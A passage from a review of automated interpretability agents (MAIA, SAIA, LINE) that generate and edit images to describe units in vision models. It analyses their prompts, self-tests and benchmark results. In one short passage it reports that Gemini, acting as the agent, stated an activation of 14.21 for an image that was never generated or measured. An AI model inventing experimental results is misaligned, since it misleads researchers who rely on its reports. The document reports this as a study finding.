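Their other main remedy suits minimal pairs better. A second model labels every image for the concept, whether or not the prompt mentioned it. An experimenter could have a vision-language model check each night and sunrise image for trees, then compare only the pairs in which both images have trees or neither does. In the example, the false effect of 2 would disappear. This works only for things the experimenter thinks to check. It also fails if trees appear in all the sunrise images and none of the night ones, because no usable pairs remain. In that case, the caption has to mention the trees.

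### From generated images to photographs

People usually want to know how a unit responds to photographs, so a result from generated images must also hold for photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* found lower activations for generated scenes, which raises some doubt about whether such results do.

The researchers studied the 64 units in the last hidden layer of their scene classifier. For each photograph, they generated one image from a list of the objects in it and another by having Stable Diffusion redraw the photograph. On average, 42 of the 64 units responded more weakly to the images made from lists than to the photographs, and 53 responded more weakly to the redrawn ones. If generation made no difference, about 32 would respond more weakly by chance.

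Some of the study's most striking results are partly due to how the researchers selected cases. In one comparison, they picked units that a photograph had activated to at least 80% of their maximum. The images made from lists activated the units less in 96% of those cases. But when a photograph already activates a unit near its maximum, almost any other image will activate it less. Even compressed copies of the same photographs activated the units less in 68% of cases.

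A fairer comparison picks each unit because its label matches an object in the photograph, regardless of how strongly it responded. These are the shares of cases in which the original photograph gave the higher activation:

| Compared with the original photograph | Original higher |
|---|---|
| Image generated from a list of objects | 66% |
| Photograph redrawn by Stable Diffusion | 74% |
| Compressed copy (JPEG) | 48% |
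| Slightly blurred copy | 51% |
| More strongly blurred copy | 57% |

So generated images seem to activate the relevant units less, and mild loss of quality doesn't explain it. The reason is less clear. An image generated from a list may leave out an object or show it small, in which case the unit should respond less. The redrawn photographs kept the layout, but some had visible distortions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with another classifier, other photographs and a newer generator, FLUX.1. The photograph gave a higher activation than the generated image in 69% of cases when the image was made from a list and in 57% when it was redrawn. Across all 64 units, however, only 34 responded more weakly to the images made from lists and 31 to the redrawn ones, which is about what chance would give. The drop may therefore be specific to units whose concept is in the picture, and its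 size clearly varies with the setting.

The effect of this drop on a minimal pair depends on its form. If generated images lower every activation by the same amount, the drop cancels when the experimenter subtracts one image's activation from the other's. If they multiply every activation by 0.8, the difference has the right sign but is too small, and a measured difference of 4.5 would correspond to about 5.6 in photographs. The worst case is a generator that draws some things more convincingly than others. Suppose a unit would return 7 for photographs of either animal, but the generator makes bear fur too smooth and the bear image gets only 6.3. The difference of 0.7 would then come from the generator.

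Li and colleagues checked some of their agent's findings against photographs. SAIA had concluded, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by a classroom background, and that YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers selected photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores:

| Model and concept | Generated: with / without | Gap | Photographs: with / without | Gap |
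|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

The gap kept the same direction for all five concepts, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each had an even chance of going either way. It shrank for all three CLIP concepts and nearly vanished for the wine glass. It grew for both YOLOv8 concepts, doubling for pedestrians and becoming five times as large for bikers.

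Larger gaps in photographs don't necessarily mean that the generated images understated the effect, because the researchers selected the photographs instead of editing them, and the selected photographs may differ in other ways. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera or partly hidden behind parked cars, and either would lower a detector's score. A better-controlled test would take photographs of people on crosswalks, have an editor paint over the stripes, and make an edit of similar size elsewhere in a second copy. Until someone does this for a given unit, it is safer to trust the direction of an effect measured on generated images than its size.

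### When the activation doesn't change

If replacing the rabbit with a bear leaves the activation unchanged, the unit may still be sensitive to which animal is there. A failed edit, too few seeds or a unit already at its floor or ceiling could produce this result, as could several other effects that occur even when the images are good and the measurement is precise.

Two effects may cancel. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 2 for long ears, and by 1 for every 4 positions covered by fur. A rabbit covering 4 positions adds 2 + 1 = 3, and a bear covering 12 adds 0 + 3 = 3. The paired difference is zero even though the unit responds to both ears and fur. Using a bear the same size as the rabbit would reveal this, because that bear adds only 1. Effects can also cancel across scenes, if the bear raises the activation in a forest and lowers it in a rowing boat, so looking at each scene before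 averaging is useful.

Something else in the picture may be enough to activate the unit by itself, as with the rabbit-or-night unit. On a beach, the bench detector gives its full score to both a metal bench and a wooden one.

The generator may also draw both captions the same way. If "a person wearing a tie" almost always produces a man, comparing it with "a man wearing a tie" will show no difference, even for a model that depends heavily on the wearer being a man. Both images match their captions, so a check for failed edits would not catch this. Other concepts are hard to draw at all. Kopf and colleagues found that one description method often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", and suggest that the method scored low partly because the generator has difficulty with such abstract prompts. A weak response to a picture of "nothing" is therefore poor evidence against the label.

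Other units in the same model can help test whether the images contain the relevant difference. If the classifier's score for "rabbit" falls sharply between the two images while the activation of the unit under study stays the same, the model has detected the change of animal, and the unit's lack of response is stronger evidence that it is insensitive to that change. If the rabbit score stays the same too, the images probably lack the relevant difference.

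To claim that a change has no important effect, the experimenter should decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is 1 in either direction. The four-seed interval for the rabbit and the bear at night, −0.15 to 1.15, extends beyond it, so an important effect remains possible. The ten-seed interval of 0.2 to 0.8 would lie within it, and the experimenter could then say that the animal has an effect in these scenes, but one too small to matter.

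## How automated agents choose the next prompt

After each result, someone has to decide what to test next. A person can do this for one unit, but a network has thousands. MAIA, SAIA and LINE leave the choice to a language model. The three systems differ in what the model is shown after each experiment, which results it is supposed to learn from, and when it stops.

### MAIA's loop

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Rott Shaham and colleagues give it the documentation for its tools and a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier. A typical run goes like this:

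1. The agent fetches the unit's dataset exemplars. This step is optional, but the agent often starts with it.
2. It summarises what the images have in common and lists several hypotheses, some general and some specific.
3. It writes a short Python program that generates or edits images to test them.
4. An interpreter runs the program and returns the activations, along with copies of the images in which only the most active regions stay bright.
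5. The agent logs the results, revises its hypotheses and goes back to step 3. Later experiments can't use results that it didn't log.
6. Once it is confident, it outputs a description and a short label.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes one such run. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks, so MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers. It then added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the neuron's activation rose. The chin and expression were already in the image, so they don't explain the rise unless the edit changed them too. The test doesn't show whether the neuron responds to a bow tie without a face. An image of a bow tie on a shop counter would test that.

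MAIA's documentation teaches this kind of test by replacing a dog on the grass with a lion or a cat. Another sample program keeps the dog but makes it sit, run or eat. The samples come without results, but invented numbers show how much such edits could settle. Suppose the agent's hypotheses are grass, animals, pets, dogs and standing dogs:

| Image | Activation | Hypotheses newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
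| Dog standing on the grass | 8 | None |
| Lion instead of the dog | 2 | Grass, animals |
| Cat instead of the dog | 2 | Pets |
| Dog sitting | 8 | Standing dogs |

Of the explanations considered, only "dogs" is left. But "dogs on grass" would also fit, because none of these edits changes the grass. The next edit should replace the grass with a carpet.

The sample program passes the same prompt to the tool three times, once each to edit the dog to be sitting, running and eating. The tool returns each edited image next to its original. If the three originals differ, the agent should compare each edited image with its own original, because the sitting and running images would show different dogs as well as different actions.

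### A rule that ignores drops

MAIA's instructions include the line "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." None of the edits in the table raised the activation above 8, so an agent that obeyed this line would finish these tests with the same five hypotheses it started with. It would ignore the two drops and the unchanged activation, which together rule out four of the five. Minimal pairs often start from an image that already activates the unit strongly, so they can mostly show only a drop or no change.

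The rule may be meant to guard against bad edits, since a low activation may only mean that the editing tool spoiled the image, while a high one shows that the unit responds to something in it. MAIA's image tools are unreliable enough that this is a real concern. But the agent could look at the image and repeat the test, which would deal with a bad edit without discarding the good edits.

The rule also conflicts with other instructions. The agent is supposed to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and it usually disproves one by getting a low activation where the hypothesis predicted a high one. Rott Shaham and colleagues use the same sentence in two other tasks, where it fits even less well. In one, the agent has to find settings in which a classifier gives an object a low score. In the other, it has to determine whether a unit responds to only one dog breed, and even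 a weak activation for a second breed is evidence that the unit does not.

GPT-4V probably doesn't strictly follow the rule to learn only from rising scores. MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA found a classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which it could hardly have discovered by following the rule exactly. Measuring how much the rule hurts the agent's results would require running the agent with and without it. A newer model that follows instructions more exactly might do worse with the same wording.

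### Confirmation bias and stopping too early

Looking for high activations can also make the agent stop too soon. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, citing the underwater image that MAIA took as the whole answer. The unit might respond to the water, the blue light or anything else in such an image.

MAIA's log may make this mistake more likely. When the agent fetches the exemplars, the tool can set an activation threshold. If later activations fall below it, the log includes an instruction to continue testing. The underwater image activated the neuron more strongly than any exemplar did, so the agent presumably got no such instruction, even though a record activation from a single image is a good reason to keep testing.

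Apart from that reminder, the agent decides when to stop based on its own confidence. Its instructions call for proof from multiple experiments but don't specify how many. A fixed number would be hard to choose, since eight human researchers using the same tools needed a median of seven interactions to describe a unit, but as many as 39 for difficult ones.

The dog-breed task has a stricter stopping rule. The agent should run more experiments if it sees any sign that a unit responds to something other than one breed, and if it remains unsure, it should lean towards answering that the unit is not selective. Under a similar rule for descriptions, the agent would not have included "underwater" in the label until it had tried the scene on land.

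MAIA's main safeguard against confirmation bias is a second instance of GPT-4V, which describes images with no record of the experiment and can summarise what several of them have in common. For example, if MAIA is testing whether a neuron responds to rabbits, it might misidentify two long blades of grass in the highlighted region as ears. The second instance has no record of that test, so it is more likely to report grass.

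Asking a second instance to describe the images helps only if the two instances make different mistakes, which they may not, since they are copies of the same model. The agent also decides when to ask, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. A confident agent may therefore skip the check when it most needs one. The sample code also sends the captions along as image titles. The tool uses them to label the descriptions it returns, but if the second instance sees them too, its descriptions aren't blind.

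More importantly, a blind description can correct how the agent interprets an image, but it can't make up for images the agent never made. Even a perfect description of the underwater scene couldn't show how the unit responds to a scene on dry land.

### SAIA's self-test

Li and colleagues released SAIA in October 2025. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and is designed to test its own conclusion before it stops. Its task is narrower than MAIA's. It starts with a score for a known concept, such as "suit", and looks for anything else that raises or lowers that score. Li and colleagues tried it on their benchmark models and on the outputs of CLIP and YOLOv8, but they didn't use it to describe hidden units, where the agent would first have to find the main concept.

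SAIA's first stage resembles MAIA's loop but drops the rule about higher activations. SAIA is instructed to draw a conclusion about each hypothesis it tested and to revise the list according to the scores.

Some of its sample programs are also better designed. One generates five images from the same prompt and averages their scores. Another generates landscapes with a tree and a river and turns them into autumn, spring and winter scenes. A third takes the highest-scoring photograph and makes three edited copies with the instructions "make it night", "make it daytime" and "make it snowing". MAIA's agent couldn't edit a photograph this way because its editing tool accepted only prompts. The night and daytime copies make a good pair because both have been edited. If the original photograph was taken in daylight, the daytime copy also shows how much editing alone changes the score.

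When SAIA reaches a conclusion, the self-test begins:

1. A separate language model writes ten prompts that should give high scores and ten that should give low ones. All twenty include the target concept, but only the first ten include the attribute that SAIA suspects.
2. An image generator draws the twenty images, and the model under study scores them.
3. If the mean scores of the two groups differ by enough, SAIA stops. Li and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment.
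4. If they don't, SAIA gets the images and scores back, together with the ten highest-scoring photographs, and starts another round.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a model gave suits higher scores in corporate settings. Some images set outside offices then scored high and some corporate ones scored lower, so SAIA tested other explanations. The instructions for this step attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make SAIA more likely to criticise it. They also tell SAIA to group all the high-scoring images together, whichever set they came from, so that it notices the unexpected ones.

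A test like this could have caught MAIA's underwater mistake. If the unit responded as strongly to scenes on dry land, ten underwater images and ten land images would have produced similar mean activations, and the agent would have had to keep testing.

SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's scores, typically the latest. Li and colleagues estimate that ten rounds cost about $3 and that each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

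A conclusion can pass the self-test and still be incomplete. Suppose a detector returns 0.8 for any bench that is wooden or on a beach, and 0.1 for other benches. SAIA concludes that the detector scores wooden benches higher. In the self-test, ten wooden benches average 0.8. If two of the ten non-wooden benches are on a beach, that group averages (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0.24. The gap is wide, so SAIA stops without discovering that the detector also responds to benches on a beach.

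Now suppose the detector returns 0.8 only for wooden benches on a beach. If two of the ten wooden benches are on a beach, the wooden group averages 0.24 and the other group 0.1. The gap is much smaller, so SAIA would probably continue and might find the second attribute.

This fits the results, though the samples are tiny. SAIA found both attributes in four of five models that required both, but in only one of five that required either one. Li and colleagues also suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, and suggest a branching search to force it to look for others. A simpler improvement would be to look at exceptions as well as mean scores. In the first example, the two beach benches that scored 0.8 were a clear sign that wood alone didn't explain the scores.

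The self-test doesn't remove confirmation bias, because a language model still decides which hypotheses to consider. Li and colleagues think this is probably why SAIA did worse on models with unusual preferences, such as a suit detector that gives higher scores when women wear the suits. SAIA can leave out the right hypothesis even though the ones it considers vary. Their average similarity within a run was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of all 130 benchmark models.

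### LINE's search for the highest score

LINE, from April 2026, is simpler. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with ten ImageNet labels, the five that activate the unit most and five random ones, and score each label using generated images. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only language model, is given the labels and their scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words. Stable Diffusion XL then generates five images of that concept with varied angles and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on those images.

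After ten rounds, the language model gets the top three concepts and proposes a concept that summarises them. LINE returns the concept with the highest score, which may be one of the original labels. The language model's proposals score highest for only about a quarter of units.

One unit, from a version of ResNet-50 trained on photographs of places, started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. LINE then tried these concepts:

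| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" had the highest score from round 3 onward. Rounds 1, 8 and 9 produced nothing new because their labels had already been scored and LINE always uses the same seeds for the same concept.

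None of the later rounds tests which part of a weightlifting picture activates the unit. Pictures of weightlifting probably show a person straining under a bar in a gym, while pictures of iron may show none of that. The gap between 1.46 and 0.23 could therefore come from the person, the pose, the room or the weights. An experimenter using minimal pairs would keep the gym and the lifter and replace the barbell with a suitcase, then keep the barbell and move the lifter to a meadow.

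The high score for "pool table" is also unexplained. The unit might respond to a kind of room that appears in both scenes, or to two unrelated things. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can focus too narrowly on the highest-scoring concept and miss others that are important for explaining a polysemantic unit.

LINE keeps low scores on its scoreboard, where the language model can learn from them. For the summary, LINE instructs the model to reason "contrastively" about what the top concepts share and lower-scoring ones lack. But the model compares words and numbers rather than images that differ in only one element, and for the summary it gets only three concepts. It proposed "table-based exercise" because it reasoned that weightlifting and pool both involve a table, a mistake that a model able to see the pictures might have noticed. The researchers compare closely matched images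 only after labelling, when they remove the labelled object from photographs to check some of the labels.

The number of rounds is fixed in advance, regardless of how clear the results are. When Zaigrajew and colleagues extended the search to 20 rounds, scores rose quickly for about five rounds, then steadily until round 15, and barely at all after that. This helps in deciding how long to search for a higher score, but the label can still be wrong when the score stops rising.

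### Testing only the units that matter

Running an agent on every unit of a large model takes a lot of compute. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by choosing the units first. It builds image classifiers that base each prediction on a limited set of features from a sparse autoencoder. Across six image datasets, the method selected an average of 145 features from dictionaries that can contain thousands. A MAIA agent then names only the selected features.

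The usual method, which takes less compute than an agent, gives each feature the label that CLIP rates as most similar. Stammer and colleagues argue that this method often misses the boundaries of a concept, while an agent can edit an image to test whether a feature responds to colour or shape. They still want a person to check the labels, and they leave verifying MAIA's labels to future work.

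## How accurate the resulting descriptions are

Nobody knows the correct description of a unit in a trained network, so researchers can't mark an agent's description of one right or wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore tested MAIA partly on artificial units, whose correct descriptions they chose. For real units, they checked how well each description predicted activations on new images. Both sets of results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an agent built on current models would be.

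### Artificial units with a known answer

Each artificial unit combines two existing models. Given a text such as "dog", Grounding DINO draws a box around each matching object and gives the match a confidence score. SAM, a segmentation model, then outlines the object in the box. The score serves as the unit's activation and the outline serves as its activation map, so MAIA can experiment on an artificial unit as it would on a real one.

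The paper reports 85 artificial units, but its appendix lists 88. Of these, 45 respond to a single concept, such as stripes, 24 are either-or units, such as "truck OR train", and 19 are conditional, such as fish given water. The concepts come from 60,000 descriptions that people had written for real units, but the researchers could use only concepts that the detector finds reliably. This excludes edge detectors and units that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern, whether in flower petals or bicycle tyres. Such units are probably harder to describe than a unit for pizza, so the artificial units make the task look easier than it is in a real network.

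MAIA's descriptions were compared with those of MILAN, a 2022 model that describes a unit from its exemplars without running experiments. Human experts also described a quarter of the units, using the same tools as MAIA. Crowdworkers saw a unit's correct label next to two descriptions and chose the description that matched the label better. For a unit that responds to tails, they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

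| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues published these figures in the ICML version of the paper and left them unchanged in a revision of February 2025.

The 53% doesn't show that MAIA beat the experts, because the true figure could easily be below 50%. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, which is implausibly small. If ten people judged each of about 21 units, the margin would be about 7 points, and wider if people judging the same unit tended to agree.

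The judges also had to pick one of the two descriptions, so a wrong description could win against a worse one. The paper doesn't split the results by type of unit. If MAIA won 95% of the comparisons with MILAN on single-concept units and only 50% on the rest, the total could still be 73%. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether MAIA works well on either-or and conditional units, which most need careful comparisons.

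### Predicting activations in trained networks

For the test on real units, the researchers took 100 units from each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer (not the detector in the artificial units); and CLIP's image encoder. The test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each description of a unit and writes seven prompts for images that should activate it strongly and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", the first group included "A Venetian mask" and the second "A red bus".
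2. The prompts based on MAIA's, MILAN's and the experts' descriptions go into one pool of 42.
3. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts from the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the researchers average the unit's activation over the positive and the neutral ones.

The shared pool can expose an incomplete description. If a unit responds to trains or dogs and MILAN's description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a dog prompt from another method as neutral for that description. The dog then activates the unit and raises MILAN's neutral average. But this works only if at least one method's description mentions dogs.

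These are the average activations, with the positive images first and the neutral ones second:

| Source of the description | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

The paper reports MAIA's neutral average for DINO as 0.54, but its figures for the individual layers average −0.22, which is the value shown in this table.

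MAIA beats MILAN in all three models. CLIP-Dissect is a stronger competitor, though it also runs no experiments. It labels a unit by comparing its activations on a fixed set of images with CLIP's scores for a list of candidate words. In ResNet-152 and CLIP, the gap between positive and neutral images is slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA (2.23 against 2.17, and 1.81 against 1.66). When the researchers rescaled each unit by its 95th-percentile activation, to keep units with a wide range from dominating the average, MAIA came out slightly ahead. The two methods are about level in these networks, so this test detects little benefit from MAIA's experiments.

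In DINO, MAIA has a clear lead, but most of that lead comes from a single layer. For the 25 units in that layer, the positive average was 6.31 for MAIA, 3.50 for MILAN and 0.81 for CLIP-Dissect. Over the other 75 units, the averages work out to 0.46 for MAIA, 0.20 for MILAN and 0.35 for CLIP-Dissect.

The results also vary with the layer's depth. In the first block of CLIP's encoder, MAIA's positive images averaged 2.10 and its neutral ones 2.07, while the experts' positive images averaged 1.65 and their neutral ones 2.15. In the last block, MAIA's positive images averaged 4.90 and its neutral ones 1.39. Early units often respond to edges, colours or simple textures, and a red bus may contain as many of these as a Venetian mask does. Low scores in early layers may therefore be partly due to the test.

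Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is often on a par with the human experts. Another test in their appendix is less flattering. Crowdworkers read a description and saw four sets of four ImageNet photographs. One set activated the unit strongly and the other three were random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 25 units per model, they picked the right set this often:

| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
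|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The experts' descriptions did best in every model, but the margins of error are about 4 to 6 points, so their lead over MAIA's is clear only for DINO. Because this test uses photographs, it also avoids the question of how the unit responds to generated images.

### Why a red bus is too easy

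A red bus has almost nothing in common with an intricate mask. A unit that responded to any mask, or to any face, would still activate more for the Venetian mask than for the bus, so the description "intricate masks" would score well even though it is too narrow. The test can show that a description is roughly right, but it provides little evidence about how specific the unit's response is.

Near misses would be a more demanding test of the description "intricate masks". A plain white mask lacks the intricate pattern, and a carved door has the pattern but isn't a mask. If the plain mask activates the unit strongly, the description is too narrow, and if the door does, the unit probably responds to the pattern. The description is good only if both activate the unit clearly less than the Venetian mask does.

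The selection step makes near misses even less likely. Another method's description might contribute a prompt for a plain mask, but GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit a description least, so it would normally choose a prompt for a bus instead. The photograph test has the same weakness, because random photographs are rarely near misses.

To fix this, GPT-4 could write neutral prompts that each change one part of the description and keep the rest. It would have to write them without access to the agent's experiments. Otherwise, the agent might be tested on comparisons it had already made.

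### Taking tools away

The researchers also repeated the prediction test with different sets of tools, using the quarter of the units that the experts had labelled. One version of MAIA could look at exemplars but not generate images, and another could generate images but not look at exemplars. A third used DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion. The table again gives positive and neutral averages:

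| Source of images | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars only | 3.53 / 1.54 | 1.48 / −0.37 | 2.34 / 1.90 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 3.62 / 1.75 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.64 / 1.53 | 1.88 / −0.27 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

Generated images helped most in CLIP, where the gap between positive and neutral images rose from 0.44 with exemplars alone to 1.87 with Stable Diffusion. In ResNet-152 it rose only from 1.99 to 2.23. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the full system, which uses both exemplars and generated images, did better on average than either reduced version. But their table does not list the full system separately, and it is unclear from the labels whether the Stable Diffusion figures include exemplars.

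This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of minimal pairs, because the exemplar-only version loses every generated image, whether or not it belongs to a matched pair. MAIA may have improved because it compared a dog with a lion in the same scene, or because it saw a wider variety of pictures. A test to separate these explanations would give two agents the same number of generated images, with one changing a single element at a time and the other writing a new scene for every prompt.

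DALL-E 3 improved the results for ResNet-152 and CLIP but not for DINO, where the positive average fell slightly. The researchers take the overall improvement as a sign that MAIA is limited by its tools and not by its ability to use them. That may be right, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test images. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 therefore has an advantage, because it learns what activates a unit in the same kind of pictures used in the test. Using a third generator for the test images would have removed this advantage.

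The language model that runs the experiments can also make the descriptions less accurate. The researchers tried LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V, and both often proposed hypotheses unrelated to the results. After testing "a dog standing on the grass", Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat lying on the grass, although there was no such image or measurement. Both models also tended to copy the sample programs from the documentation instead of designing experiments. Newer models have replaced these two, but it is still sensible to check an agent's final description against the activations the program returned.

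### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

The dog-breed experiment is a better test of specificity because MAIA has to rule out the most tempting wrong answer, the background. The pictures come from Spawrious, a set of generated images that links each breed to a background in the training images and changes the pairings in the test images. A ResNet-18 trained on the biased images classified 73.1% of the test images correctly.

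To improve on this without any unbiased images, the researchers started with the 512 units in the classifier's final layer and chose the 50 most informative using ℓ1 regression, which fits a model with many weights set to zero. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50, varying the breed and the background, and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background. A simple classifier fitted to the biased data with only those 22 units reached 83.7% accuracy.

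| Units | Number | Data for choosing or fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | Biased | 73.1% |
| Chosen by ℓ1 regression | 50 | Biased | 77.9% |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | Biased | 70.5% |
| Chosen by stricter ℓ1 regression | 22 | Biased | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | Biased | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | Biased | 69.0% |
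| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Biased | 83.7% |
| Chosen by ℓ1 regression | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Chosen by stricter ℓ1 regression | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection of units accounts for only part of the 10.6-point gain. Cutting the classifier down to 50 units added 4.8 points before MAIA ran any experiments, and MAIA's selection among those 50 added another 5.8. Using fewer units doesn't explain the 5.8 points, since the other sets of 22 or 23 units chosen with biased data did much worse.

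The comparison with GPT-4V is the most useful for judging what experiments add, because MAIA runs on the same model. When GPT-4V saw only the exemplars, the resulting choice of units did no better than a random choice. This is expected, because exemplars alone can't distinguish a unit that responds to labradors from one that responds to beaches if most of the labradors are on beaches. MAIA could test which it was with an image of a labrador in snow.

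But part of the difference may come from the instructions. GPT-4V only described the exemplars, and the researchers then kept the units whose descriptions mentioned dogs but not backgrounds. They asked MAIA directly whether each unit was selective for one breed, and told it to look for evidence against that. Giving GPT-4V the same question with only the exemplars would show how much the experiments contributed.

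The result also comes from one choice of 22 units in one classifier, reported without a margin of error. Accuracy varied by about 5 points between random choices of 22 units, so a second run of MAIA could give a noticeably different figure. The conditions were also favourable, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the Spawrious images and MAIA used v1.5, so its test images probably looked much like the ones the classifier had learned from. The gain might be smaller with a classifier trained on photographs.

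### SAIA's benchmark

Li and colleagues built a larger set of models with known answers, a benchmark of 130 object detectors that each give higher scores when a certain attribute is present. A vase detector might score vases higher when they hold flowers, and a clock detector might score analogue clocks higher than other clocks. The attributes fall into 18 categories. Nearly half the models depend on the age or gender of a person near the object, and half of those reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the person is a man.

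To score a description, the researchers generate ten images that should get high scores and ten that should get low ones, as in SAIA's self-test. They then divide the detector's actual scores into high and low, and count how many of the twenty images fall on the predicted side. SAIA's average score rose over its rounds of self-testing and ended above those of three simpler methods:

- a MILAN-style method that looks only at exemplars;
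- a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-test;
- the best of ten runs of that agent.

SAIA gets up to ten rounds, and it did better than the best of ten separate runs. This suggests that learning from failed conclusions helps, beyond the benefit of having more attempts.

However, SAIA has an advantage because the final score closely resembles its self-test. SAIA continues until a conclusion does well on one set of twenty generated images, and the researchers then grade that conclusion on another set. This selection would by itself produce some of the rise in score over the rounds. The best-of-ten method also selects by the score, so comparing SAIA with it is fairer than the other two comparisons.

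A second measure avoids the problem by comparing each conclusion with the true description. GPT-4 was given the true description and two candidates, and chose the candidate closer in meaning. For detectors that depended strongly on their attribute, it chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of the comparisons with the three simpler methods. Equally accurate methods would each be chosen 50% of the time, so SAIA's advantage is modest.

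### Two attributes at once

The 130 detectors each depend on one attribute. Li and colleagues made ten more that depend on two, using five pairs: a red bus in a city, a man's tie in an office, a wooden bench on a beach, a vase with flowers in a home and a woman's apron in a kitchen. For each pair, one detector gives its full score only if both attributes are present, and the other gives it if either is. The table shows how many of the attributes each agent found, out of five detectors of each type:

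| Detector and agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, MAIA-style agent | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both required, SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either enough, MAIA-style agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either enough, SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Five detectors are too few for precise percentages. The 95% confidence interval is 28% to 99% for SAIA's 80% on "and" detectors, and 1% to 72% for its 20% on "or" detectors.

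The self-test tends to reveal a missing attribute in an "and" detector, but with an "or" detector SAIA can stop after finding one. Stopping early explains only one of the four "or" failures, since SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. The researchers also observed that the agent had more trouble isolating the attributes in these detectors and sometimes settled on something that often appears with them, as it did with traditional park benches.

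The images an agent starts from probably contribute to this. The highest-scoring photographs for the "and" detector should nearly all show wooden benches on beaches, so both attributes are easy to notice. Replacing either the wood with metal or the beach with a street lowers the score. For the "or" detector, the top photographs can include wooden benches in parks and metal benches on beaches, which have neither attribute in common. Even if the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach, neither replacement changes the score on its own because the other attribute is still present, which is also why the fox captions needed a fourth version.

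The self-test might even reject a correct answer. Li and colleagues say that its low-scoring set contains images with only some or none of the suspected attributes. This suits a neuron that responds only when all the attributes are present, but not one that responds to any of them. If SAIA correctly concluded "wooden or on a beach" and the low-scoring set included a wooden bench in a city, that bench would score high and count against the conclusion. The language model that writes the prompts may avoid this, but it isn't instructed to treat "and" and "or" differently.

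Starting from an image with a low score would help identify "or" detectors. A metal bench in a car park has neither attribute, so making it wooden or moving it to a beach would raise the score. With an "and" detector, neither edit alone would do so. Since the detector's type isn't known in advance, the agent should take an image with a high score and remove suspected attributes one at a time, then take one with a low score and add them one at a time.

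## Edited image pairs in studies of the brain

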